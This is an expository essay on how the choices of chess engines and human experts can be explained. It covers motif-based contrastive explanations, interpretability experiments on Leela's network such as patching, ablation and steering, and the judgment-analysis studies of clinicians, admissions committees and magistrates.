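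The kings can't receive shares, because no engine can evaluate a board without them. In a well-known game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move was a quiet king move to g1, so the attribution leaves out the piece that should move.

Spinnato's method also has practical limits. It can test every combination of pieces only when there are about fourteen or fewer besides the kings. Fourteen pieces have 16,384 combinations, and a full board has more than a billion. Larger positions need sampling, which may miss important combinations. Spinnato also let Stockfish search the original position for five seconds but each altered one for only a tenth of a second, so some differences may come from the shorter search.

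The shares are more useful for comparing engines. In a position from the 2018 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a later version of Stockfish gave a white rook a share of 41 points and the black queen 30 points in the other direction. Leela gave them 35 each. Both engines preferred White, but the shares show where their evaluations differed.

None of this yet explains why an engine chooses one move over another. The shares, like a probe's reading, describe the position before AlphaZero's pawn push, so they are the same for d5 and c6. Comparing the shares after each move might show that a pawn's share had risen, but not what the pawn does there. Players usually want an idea, such as a weak king or a trapped bishop, that only one of the moves creates.

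### Comparing two moves

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) look for such ideas directly. They give contrastive explanations, which show why one output occurred instead of a named alternative. Given two moves, they ask what becomes true after the better move but not the other. Their answers are motifs, features that a position either has or lacks, such as a passed pawn. Each motif is a short computer function that returns true or false, so anyone can test it on new positions.

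To build a test, they took 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish 18 gave the best move an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns and rated an alternative at least 0.75 pawns lower. Stockfish then continued the game from both moves, and Press and Golubev collected three groups of positions from each starting point:

- Positives come from play after the best move and keep its advantage.
- Negatives come from play after the alternative, without that advantage.
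- Nearby negatives also follow the best move, but a later mistake throws the advantage away.

All the positions are quiet, with neither king in check and no obvious way to win material at once.

The nearby negatives are meant to catch accidental differences. In one case, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" was true in the positives and false in the negatives, so it separated the two moves perfectly. But the pawn was still on d6 after the later mistake, when the advantage had gone. The pawn's position was a by-product of the move and did little to explain why it was good.

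A language model proposes a motif from four positives and four negatives. The test then uses eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives, all new to the model. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups. A motif that gets every positive and negative right but every nearby negative wrong scores 0, even though its average accuracy is 67%.

Language models did badly when Press and Golubev simply asked them for motifs. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2%. Many of their motifs described where particular pieces happened to stand. One of Fable 5's motifs required White's queen to be on d1 and Black's on a5.

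### How BinProp finds motifs

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has a language model build up a list of general motifs before it explains any move. The list comes from 200,000 positions from strong players' online games, half of them winning for the player to move and half losing. For 100 rounds, the method repeats these steps:

1. The language model proposes a motif.
2. A program calculates Δ, the motif's frequency in winning positions minus its frequency in losing ones.
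3. The program rejects the motif if Δ is one percentage point or less.
4. It also rejects a motif if more than 70% of the winning positions where it is true also have some motif already on the list. If the newcomer has the higher Δ, it replaces the old one instead.
5. The language model receives the result and tries again.

For example, "ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points.

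To explain a particular move, BinProp tests the listed motifs on the four positives and four negatives. A motif's fit is the share of positives in which it is true or the share of negatives in which it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp then ranks the motifs by Δ × fit, and a language model turns the top three into sentences.

This method can rank a common idea above the one that matters locally. Fable 5's list includes a material motif with a Δ of 56 points and a motif about having the only bishop pair, with a Δ of 4.4. If the material motif fits only half the examples, it scores 28, which is still far more than the 4.4 the bishop-pair motif scores if it fits them all.

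With BinProp, Fable 5's score rose to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 20.5%. The average for eight language models rose from 7.9% to 23.5%. All eight improved, although the 95% interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of 4.2 points includes zero. BinProp also helped every model in Go and shogi. In draughts it helped seven of the eight, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

A rule that returned true or false at random would score about 35% on average, higher than any of the eight models achieved in chess. It would get four positions in eight right on average, but the score comes from the worst of its three groups, which would average about 2.8. Real motifs can score lower because related positions share many features, so a motif like the pawn on d6 tends to be wrong about a whole group at once. The scores are therefore hard to interpret on their own, and they are not the percentage of moves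 that BinProp explains. A method might also gain a little just by proposing more erratic motifs.

Other evidence suggests that the scores do measure something about chess. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from random sets of ten motifs, with one weight per motif, and tested how often they agreed with Stockfish about which of two lines was better. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often (a correlation of 0.66).

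### General knowledge and one position

A list of motifs is a kind of global explanation, because it describes what winning positions usually have in common. As explained earlier, it can't explain a particular move on its own. The eight example positions supply local information, but a language model given only those may base its explanation on an incidental detail, such as a pawn on d6.

The results for one model, GLM-5.2, show that BinProp needs both:

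| What the method used | Score |
|---|---|
| General list, without checking the example positions | 1.2% |
| Example positions, without the general list | 5.1% |
| Both | 23.3% |

For local explanations, the important step is checking whether a motif fits the examples. Among the GLM-5.2 motifs that passed this check, choosing at random worked as well as ranking by Δ × fit.

A general list of motifs can make an explanation less specific. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas. One of these motifs is true if the player has a profitable capture, a passed pawn, an attack on the enemy king or any of several other targets, provided certain other conditions also hold. Its function returns the same answer whichever target is present, so the motif's name doesn't explain the move. Press and Golubev therefore record which part of the function returned true and which pieces were involved,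 and build the written explanation from that.

### What chess masters preferred

Fifteen titled players, ranging from national to international master, compared BinProp's explanations with those from simple prompting. Each question showed two positions and two explanations, without indicating which method had produced each explanation. The players chose the explanation that better accounted for why one position was better for White or Black.

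The masters preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. The interval is wide because each player answered many questions and several players judged the same pairs, so the choices were not independent. The interval includes 50%, so masters may have no preference between the methods.

On questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6%. This adds little evidence, though Press and Golubev treat it as encouraging. If most questions lean slightly towards one method, keeping only the unanimous ones will usually make the lean look stronger. The interval for these questions, from 48.4% to 94.7%, also includes 50%.

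Even a clear preference would have shown only that the explanations made sense to strong players. A master can judge whether a weak king makes a position worse, but cannot tell from two diagrams whether the king's weakness affected Stockfish's choice.

### A move's merits and its causes

Press and Golubev acknowledge that their score tests whether ideas generalise to new positions, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". BinProp uses Stockfish's moves and scores but not the internals of its network. If a safe king usually comes with active rooks, a motif about the king could pass the test even if Stockfish's network had responded only to the rooks.

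Why a move is good and why an engine played it are therefore separate questions. Opening with the king's pawn is good because it takes space in the centre and opens lines for the queen and a bishop, but the program described earlier played it because a coin landed heads. A chess book could correctly explain the move's merits without explaining why the program played it.

Bad moves also show the difference between a move's merits and its cause. If AlphaZero's search runs out of time and the program plays a losing move, the move may have no merits to describe, but it still has a cause. Press and Golubev explain mistakes by world champions by comparing the move played with Stockfish's choice. This comparison can show what Kasparov's move gave up, but not why he played it.

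The same is true of their most famous example, move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's team had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Press and Golubev found three motifs that hold after the move but not after three alternatives. The alternatives and continuations came from KataGo, a different program. The motifs may well identify what was good about the move, but they are not evidence of what happened inside AlphaGo.

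Starting closer to an engine's internal activity doesn't guarantee a better score on this test. Concept-Guided Chess Commentary uses probes to read 21 concepts from Leela's network and gives the five highest-ranked to a language model. With Fable 5 writing the commentary, it scored 5.1%. For a knight move to e4 in a 1980 game, its commentary mentioned that the knight was in the centre, while BinProp's explanation included material, king safety and attacking pressure. The low score shows that the commentary generalised poorly, but the probes may still have been right about Leela. A network can also contain a concept without using it, as the earlier probe results showed.

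Fluent explanations make it easier to confuse a move's merits with the causes of the engine's choice. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected one of Leela's networks to a language model. The result, QUEEN, chooses a move, gives a principal variation and explains both in prose. It plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster. In ordinary positions, its first move was not a mistake 97% of the time, but its whole line was free of mistakes only 67% of the time. It can therefore recommend a good move and support it with a flawed line.

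Bhaskar and colleagues graded QUEEN's explanations on the strength of its moves, the soundness of its lines and the quality of its prose. None of these criteria tests whether the stated reasons produced the move. The researchers did check whether QUEEN was copying Leela's choice and justifying it afterwards. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538 of 1,000 positions that had at least five moves of nearly equal quality. This is good evidence against simple copying, but it also means that QUEEN's prose can't serve as an explanation of Leela's choices, even though Leela's network is part of QUEEN.

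When a strong engine chooses a move, the move's merits are still a reasonable place to start looking for the cause. Because AlphaZero learned from the results of its games, features that help it win are more likely to influence its moves than features that don't. But many of these features occur together, and training could have made the network depend on any of them. To find out which one decided a move, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the move changes.

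A student who wants to play better often doesn't need to know what caused the engine's move, because a sound idea is useful whether or not the engine used it, but someone who wants to predict the engine's mistakes does. If AlphaZero had pushed its pawn to d5 because of a pattern that usually, but not always, accompanies a weak king, an explanation about the king would be good advice for the student. But it would lead someone predicting the engine's mistakes to expect the same push in positions where the king is weak and the pattern is missing.

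## A known mechanism that fails to explain some moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports changes of this kind inside one of Leela's networks, a 15-layer transformer. The results show that the network's policy looks ahead without any tree search. A slightly smaller Leela network has reached a rating above 2,600 on Lichess playing without tree search.

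A network without search might play well by rules of thumb about the current position, for example that knight forks are usually good. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether Leela's network also uses information about later moves. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a much smaller network did not. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, the numbers it holds for h4 should already affect its choice of the knight move.

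### Patching, ablation and probing

This network has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares at every layer, so researchers can change the list for one square at a time.

Activation patching replaces some of the numbers a network computes for one position with those it computes for another. Jenner and colleagues made a second version of each puzzle by adding, removing or moving one piece so that the winning move no longer worked. They then reran the network on the original puzzle, replacing the numbers at one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the winning move's probability fell, the network had depended on the information at that square.

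They measured the fall in a move's log odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a move with probability p. At layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first ply's landing square and the altered square, patching the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

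Ablation sets part of a network to zero. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which carry information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights for this, one for each ordered pair of squares. Head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third ply's landing square to the first ply's. Ablating only the weight for that pair of squares lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than ablating the other 4,095 weights together.

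Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, the tool that other researchers had used to find concepts in AlphaZero. It predicted the third ply's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The effects of patching and ablation show that the network uses this information, which a probe's score does not show.

How the network uses the information is less clear. It might work through the moves in order, or it might recognise a whole pattern, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a line for a rook. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the algorithm, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

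Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the mechanism depends on the type of position. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move goes to a different square, and much less when all three plies end on different squares. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh ply, and evidence that the network considers more than one line. Disrupting the squares involved in one winning line often led the network to choose the other.

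### Reading a preference from each layer

However, in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of sharp positions where look-ahead does not explain the network's moves. They extended the work considerably in a 2026 revision.

Each layer of the network adds its results to a running set of numbers for each square, and the network calculates its policy from the final numbers. To read a preference after layer 9, Sandmann and colleagues replaced everything the later layers would add with zeros, kept the steps that rescale the numbers, and calculated the policy as usual. The layers run from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last.

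Sandmann and colleagues had these shortened networks play each other. The Elo rating rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1,117 after layer 11, then to 1,356, 1,670 and finally 2,268 for the full network. The last layer added about 600 points.

In some puzzles, however, the later layers make the answer worse. A puzzle is "forgotten" if the right first move has the highest probability after some earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues kept only hard puzzles in which the full network gave every later move of the solution a probability above 50% once it reached that point, so the network could continue the winning line if someone else started it. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 in a similar selection of puzzles that the network solves, so forgetting is not rare in such positions.

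In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material falls below its starting level at some point. The solution nearly always begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but the network chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of cases.

The network's value output also favored the position after the right move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. The average winning chance it gave was 21.6% before the move and rose to 75.6% only after the right move, so the result doesn't mean that the value and policy outputs conflict about the same position.

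Look-ahead was still present in most of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues counted it as present if patching the third ply's landing square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test this way. The single weight in head 12 of layer 12 again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

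### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check. According to Stockfish, every other move leaves Black more than four pawns behind. The table gives the policy's probability for four queen moves.

| Reading | Takes f1 | Takes h2 | To d7 | To c8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
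| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 24.7% | 37.0% |

The capture on f1 is the most probable move after every layer from 0 to 13. At layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head, its probability rises to 88%, while that of the capture on h2 falls almost to zero. The last two layers then reverse this, and the network retreats its queen to c8, a move that had almost no probability until layer 13.

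The network was looking ahead in this position too. When Sandmann and colleagues set the one weight in head 12 to zero, the capture's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead favoured the capture, but something else outweighed it. Knowing that the network looks ahead therefore doesn't explain why it chose c8, and someone who knew only that would have predicted the capture on f1.

Adding that the last layers favour safe moves could improve the global explanation, but it still wouldn't settle which tendency is stronger in a given position. In one of the solved puzzles, for example, the right move is a knight sacrifice on g3, and the last layer raised its probability from 49% to 88%.

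### Steering the network away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solutions. To measure this preference, they used Stockfish 8's formulas to calculate how much each legal move changed a concept such as king safety. They then averaged the changes, weighting each by the move's probability after a given layer.

For example, suppose one move improves king safety by 20 centipawns and the only other move reduces it by 10. If a layer gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%, the average change in king safety is −2.5 centipawns. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, the average becomes +12.5, so the later layer favours king safety more.

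Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured making threats and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers moved towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues tested the idea by steering, which means adding the same list of numbers to every square's activity at one layer. They calculated which direction would most increase the network's preference for a concept, then pushed the activity along or against it. The best results came from making the network give less weight to the opponent's threats at layer 13. On 10,000 puzzles of mixed difficulty, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed on 129 it had solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that were also among the 10,000.

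### Are the layer readings real preferences?

The network learned to turn only the final layer's numbers into a policy, so a policy read from layer 6 might be meaningless. The steady rise in playing strength across layers is evidence against this, because meaningless readings would not produce it. Keeping certain constants from the later layers instead of setting them to zero also made little difference, changing the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in four other Leela networks.

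Some researchers train a separate decoder for each layer. Sandmann and colleagues point out that such decoders learn to reproduce the final output. Training would therefore penalise the disagreements the team wanted to study.

These are good reasons to take the readings seriously, but a high reading doesn't always mean the network has found the solution. In the puzzle above, the capture on f1 was already the most probable move after layer 0, long before the look-ahead head. At that point four queen captures shared 98% of the probability, so the reading may have reflected little more than a bias towards capturing with the queen. A puzzle can therefore count as forgotten because a bias like this gave the right move a high probability in an early layer.

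Sandmann and colleagues have a better test for the late layers. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still led after layer 13. Setting the one look-ahead weight to zero removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights and 5.8% when they removed only the largest of the others. Removing both the look-ahead weight and the corresponding weight from a head in layer 13 raised the figure to 44.4%.

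In those puzzles, the reading depended on look-ahead. The percentages are lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes. But the right move led after layer 13 in only 44% of all forgotten puzzles, so the evidence that the network computed a solution and then discarded it is stronger for some puzzles than others.

### Does steering identify the cause?

A change can correct an output without reversing what caused it. For example, adding 15 to every score would turn the toy evaluator's −10 into +5, even though the exposed king caused the −10.

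Steering against safe play worked much better than steering in 50 random directions, which suggests that not just any disturbance would have helped. Steering could still work simply by making the network play more captures and checks, which are often the answer in puzzles. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues measured how closely each of Stockfish's concepts tracked captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that tracked them more closely tended to work better for steering, but all four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicted, though the safety of the player's own king did so only slightly.

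Steering at layer 2 worked almost as well as steering at layer 13, which is surprising if the problem lies in the last layers. Early steering might have helped the network find better solutions from the start, so Sandmann and colleagues read every layer again in the 240 forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 had recovered. The middle layers changed little, and about three quarters of the right move's gain in log odds came in the final layer. Early steering seems to have worked mainly by weakening the late override.

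These checks make a preference for safe play the best available explanation of the general pattern, but they don't prove that it caused every override. Steering failed on 28.3% of the forgotten puzzles. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the right move never led at any layer, so it does more than remove an override. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the mechanism behind the preference, that they ran the causal tests on only one network, and that Stockfish's concepts may not match the network's own.

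Safe play is a well-supported hypothesis for a particular move, such as the queen's retreat to c8, but confirming it would require finding what the last two layers responded to in that position. Some overrides are also very narrow. In another puzzle, a queen sacrifice that forces mate in two finished with 35.99%, just behind a pawn move with 36.12%, so almost any small influence could have decided the choice.

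### With the tree search switched on

Leela normally plays with a tree search, which corrects most of these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on the number of positions searched. They also tried a version whose policy came from the reading after layer 13.

| Positions searched | Solved with the normal policy | Solved with the layer 13 policy |
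|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first figure is zero by definition, because an engine that searches only one position plays the policy's top move. The search recovers because it evaluates the position after each move it tries. In the puzzle with the queen, the network's value is about +1.00 after the capture on f1 and −0.99 after the retreat to c8. Once the search has tried the capture, this difference strongly favors returning to it, despite its low policy probability.

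Removing the last layer's influence would not improve the engine overall. On the 23,601 solved puzzles, the policy from layer 13 found only 76.7% of the right moves without search.

Sandmann and colleagues also used the search to check whether training had taught the network these mistakes. Leela's policy learns to match the visit counts from a search, so they ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, and the network seems to have applied a habit that works in ordinary games to positions where that habit fails.

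A late preference for safe play may therefore explain why the network alone retreats its queen, but when the full engine finds a forgotten solution, it does so because of the search.

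## General models of human experts

Researchers can model a human expert by collecting many of the expert's decisions and fitting a surrogate to them. They can't set a weight in the expert's brain to zero and see whether the next decision changes, as they can with a neural network. Psychologists were fitting surrogates to experts decades before anyone fitted one to a neural network. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to a 1923 farming article in which Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using linear models to find out how judges at corn shows rated the corn.

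### Judgment analysis

The method is now known as judgment analysis, or policy capturing. It usually has four steps:

1. List the cues, which are the pieces of information the expert has about each case, and express each one as a number.
2. Ask the expert to judge many cases, and include some of them twice to see how consistent the judgments are.
3. Find the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the judgments.
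4. Test that sum on cases left out of step 3.

For an expert with k cues, the model is

J = a + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₖXₖ

where J is the predicted judgment, the X's are the cues, and the constant a and the weights w make the squared errors as small as possible. A large weight means that the judgment changes a lot when that cue changes and the others stay the same.

Suppose a chess trainer rates White's prospects from 0 to 10 in four positions that differ only in whether White is a pawn ahead and whether White's king is safe:

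| Position | Trainer's rating | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Level, king exposed | 2 | 1.5 |
| Pawn ahead, king exposed | 3 | 3.5 |
| Level, king safe | 6 | 6.5 |
| Pawn ahead, king safe | 9 | 8.5 |

The best-fitting equation is

rating = 1.5 + 2 × (1 if a pawn ahead) + 5 × (1 if the king is safe)

The equation accounts for 97% of the variation in the ratings, and we can fairly conclude that this trainer cares more about the king than about a pawn. But the extra pawn added one point when the king was exposed and three when it was safe. The weight of 2 is the average of these two effects and is wrong for both kinds of position.

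The half-point errors might also be noise, if the trainer would give slightly different ratings next week. Four ratings aren't enough to tell, so researchers repeat some cases.

Real experts are often about as easy to fit. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe a 1954 study in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. The researchers fitted a model to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation was 0.85. (A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no straight-line relationship between them.)

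### Calcite and aragonite

A close fit does not mean that the clinicians were adding up weighted scores in their heads. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, illustrates this with two equations:

J = X + Y

J = √(X² + 2XY + Y²)

They look like different mental procedures, but they give the same answer whenever X + Y is not negative. If one predicts a judge perfectly, so does the other, and the judgments alone can't show which procedure the judge followed, if either.

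Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a word borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, so the formula explains only some of their properties. Similarly, a paramorphic model reproduces an expert's judgments but is not meant to describe the process that produced them, so it may be accurate without being faithful to that process.

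Rorer's *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures* tested how misleading a good fit can be by using a computer as the judge. Rorer and colleagues at the Oregon Research Institute programmed the computer with 11 known rules for rating applicants on three cues, each scored from 0 to 3. One rule multiplied two of the cues together. A weighted sum never multiplies one cue by another, yet its predictions correlated 0.88 with that rule's ratings. If the judge had been a person, a researcher would probably have concluded that the person was adding the cues.

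The fit was worse for rules that used one cue to decide which cue to look at next. Rorer adds that the fit breaks down when one cue reverses the meaning of another. He says that ten years of searching had turned up good examples only in the stock market, where heavy trading is supposed to be a good sign when prices are rising and a bad one when they are falling. Chess has many examples, such as exchanging pieces, which usually helps the player who is ahead in material and hurts the one who is behind, so a single weight for exchanges would be wrong for both.

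### Models that beat the clinicians

A model of an expert can even do the job better than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They rated each patient from a profile of 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Goldberg checked the ratings against the patients' existing diagnoses of either psychosis or neurosis.

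Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses and their models' ratings correlated 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than their clinicians, though no model's correlation was more than 0.07 higher. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their clinicians.

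Goldberg used two equations to explain when a model will win:

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

clinician's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

All the symbols are correlations. Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well the weighted sum that models the clinician predicts the clinician's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between their prediction errors, so it is positive if the clinician noticed something useful that a weighted sum misses.

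The averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. For the clinician, multiplying by Rₛ lowers the first term to 0.24, and the second term adds about 0.05. The clinicians picked up something their models missed, but they gained less from it than they lost by departing from their own weights.

Goldberg attributes the loss to inconsistency. People get tired, bored or distracted, and rate the same profile differently on different days, while an equation always gives the same answer. This is plausible, but Rₛ would also be below 1 for a clinician who applied some complicated and useless rule with perfect consistency. Distinguishing inconsistency from such a rule would require repeated ratings of the same profiles, which Goldberg doesn't report.

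Goldberg's averaged ratings do support the explanation. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient should cancel much of the random error, and the averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. A model of these averages correlated only 0.33 with the diagnoses, so modelling no longer helped once averaging had removed most of the noise.

### Equal weights and random weights

Dawes went further and asked whether the expert's weights mattered at all. The best-known example concerns 111 graduate students admitted to the University of Oregon's psychology department between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated how well the students were doing. Dawes tried to predict those ratings from three numbers in each application: the score on a standard entrance test, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's college.

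Dawes put the three numbers on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The total correlated 0.48 with the later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings of the applicants.

The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. With so few students, the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, so on its own this comparison is weak evidence that adding three numbers beats a committee. Other studies that Dawes collected point the same way, though. The table gives correlations with the actual outcome:

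| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's diagnoses | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon admissions | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, chose the weights at random, except that each cue had to count in the right direction. They did this 10,000 times for each task. The random models did about as well as the models of the judges, or better.

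If random weights do just as well, Goldberg's result is no evidence that the clinician's particular weights were wise, so it doesn't show that the model succeeds by extracting the clinician's wisdom and discarding the noise. Weighted sums tend to correlate with each other even when their weights are quite different. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated cues with the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

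Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the recorded features did. Dawes thought chess was similar, since earlier research had found that grandmasters consider no more moves than weaker experts but know which ones to look at.

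Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and their models 72%. Goldberg rescaled some lopsided financial figures, fitted the models again and found that 72% of the models were more accurate than their loan officers. Whether the model or the expert is more accurate can therefore depend on how the researcher prepares the cues.

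### What a model of an expert leaves out

Suppose one of Goldberg's clinicians rated a patient 5 in the morning and, without recognising the profile, rated the same patient 9 when tired that evening. A model of the clinician would predict the same rating both times, say 5, which may well be closer to the truth about the patient than 9. But the model can't correctly explain the 9, because the clinician gave it out of tiredness, which isn't among the 11 scores.

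Such a model is more accurate than the expert because it leaves out whatever varies from one occasion to the next. But this also makes it a poor guide to some of the expert's decisions, because what it leaves out is sometimes the cause. The cause can also be something unusual about a patient that the clinician noticed and the weights don't capture. A correlation calculated over 861 patients can't identify which decisions had such causes.

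### What experts say about their weights

A model fitted to an expert's judgments can be compared with the expert's own description of how they judge in general. Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to their importance and compared the result with the fitted weights. Two of the judges had estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. One judge's points agreed closely with the fitted weights. The other's differed substantially from them for three cues, even though the model predicted this judge's estimates better, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.83 for the first judge.

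Hoffman also studied a counselling psychologist who judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores. The psychologist explained at length that he looked for patterns, that certain scores mattered only in pairs, and that he mostly ignored scores near the average. Hoffman built a model with these features, and it correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments, slightly less than the 0.91 for an ordinary weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

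But the weighted sum's success doesn't refute the psychologist, who may still have been looking for patterns. Rorer's artificial judges show that a weighted sum can closely imitate a judge who does multiply cues together.

The gap between stated and fitted rules matters more when the decisions can put someone in jail. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) studied 81 magistrates in England and Wales, who decide whether defendants go free while they wait for the next hearing. Each magistrate decided 41 invented cases that varied in nine cues, including the seriousness of the offence, what the prosecution had asked for, and the defendant's age, race, gender and ties to the community. Dhami used 27 cases to fit a model of each magistrate and seven to test it. The other seven were repeats, included to measure consistency. The magistrates then ranked the nine cues by importance.

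Dhami tested whether a simple rule could predict the magistrates' decisions better than a weighted sum of the cues. Twenty-seven cases are too few for a reliable regression on nine cues, so Dhami set the weights by a simpler method. The simple rule checks between one and three cues in turn. It predicts a punitive decision (custody, or bail with conditions) as soon as one counts against the defendant, and unconditional bail if none does. For 61 of the 81 magistrates, the best version of the rule used a single cue.

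The magistrates' stated rankings of the cues barely correlated with the fitted rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.09 and a statistically significant correlation for only one magistrate. Of the 61 magistrates whose fitted rule used one cue, 13 named that cue as the most important, compared with about seven expected if they had picked one of the nine cues at random. As a group, the magistrates ranked the cues that bail law recognises higher than the fitted rankings did. They ranked others lower, including gender, which was in the fitted rules of 14 magistrates.

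The fitted rules aren't accurate enough to show that the magistrates didn't know, or wouldn't admit, how they made their decisions. For the 70 lay magistrates, who are unpaid and not legally qualified, the rules matched 74% of the decisions used to fit them but only 65% of the decisions in the seven test cases. A weighted sum matched 73% and 59%. With 27 cases, a cue can easily rank first by chance, and a magistrate who ranked the cues correctly would then appear to lack insight.

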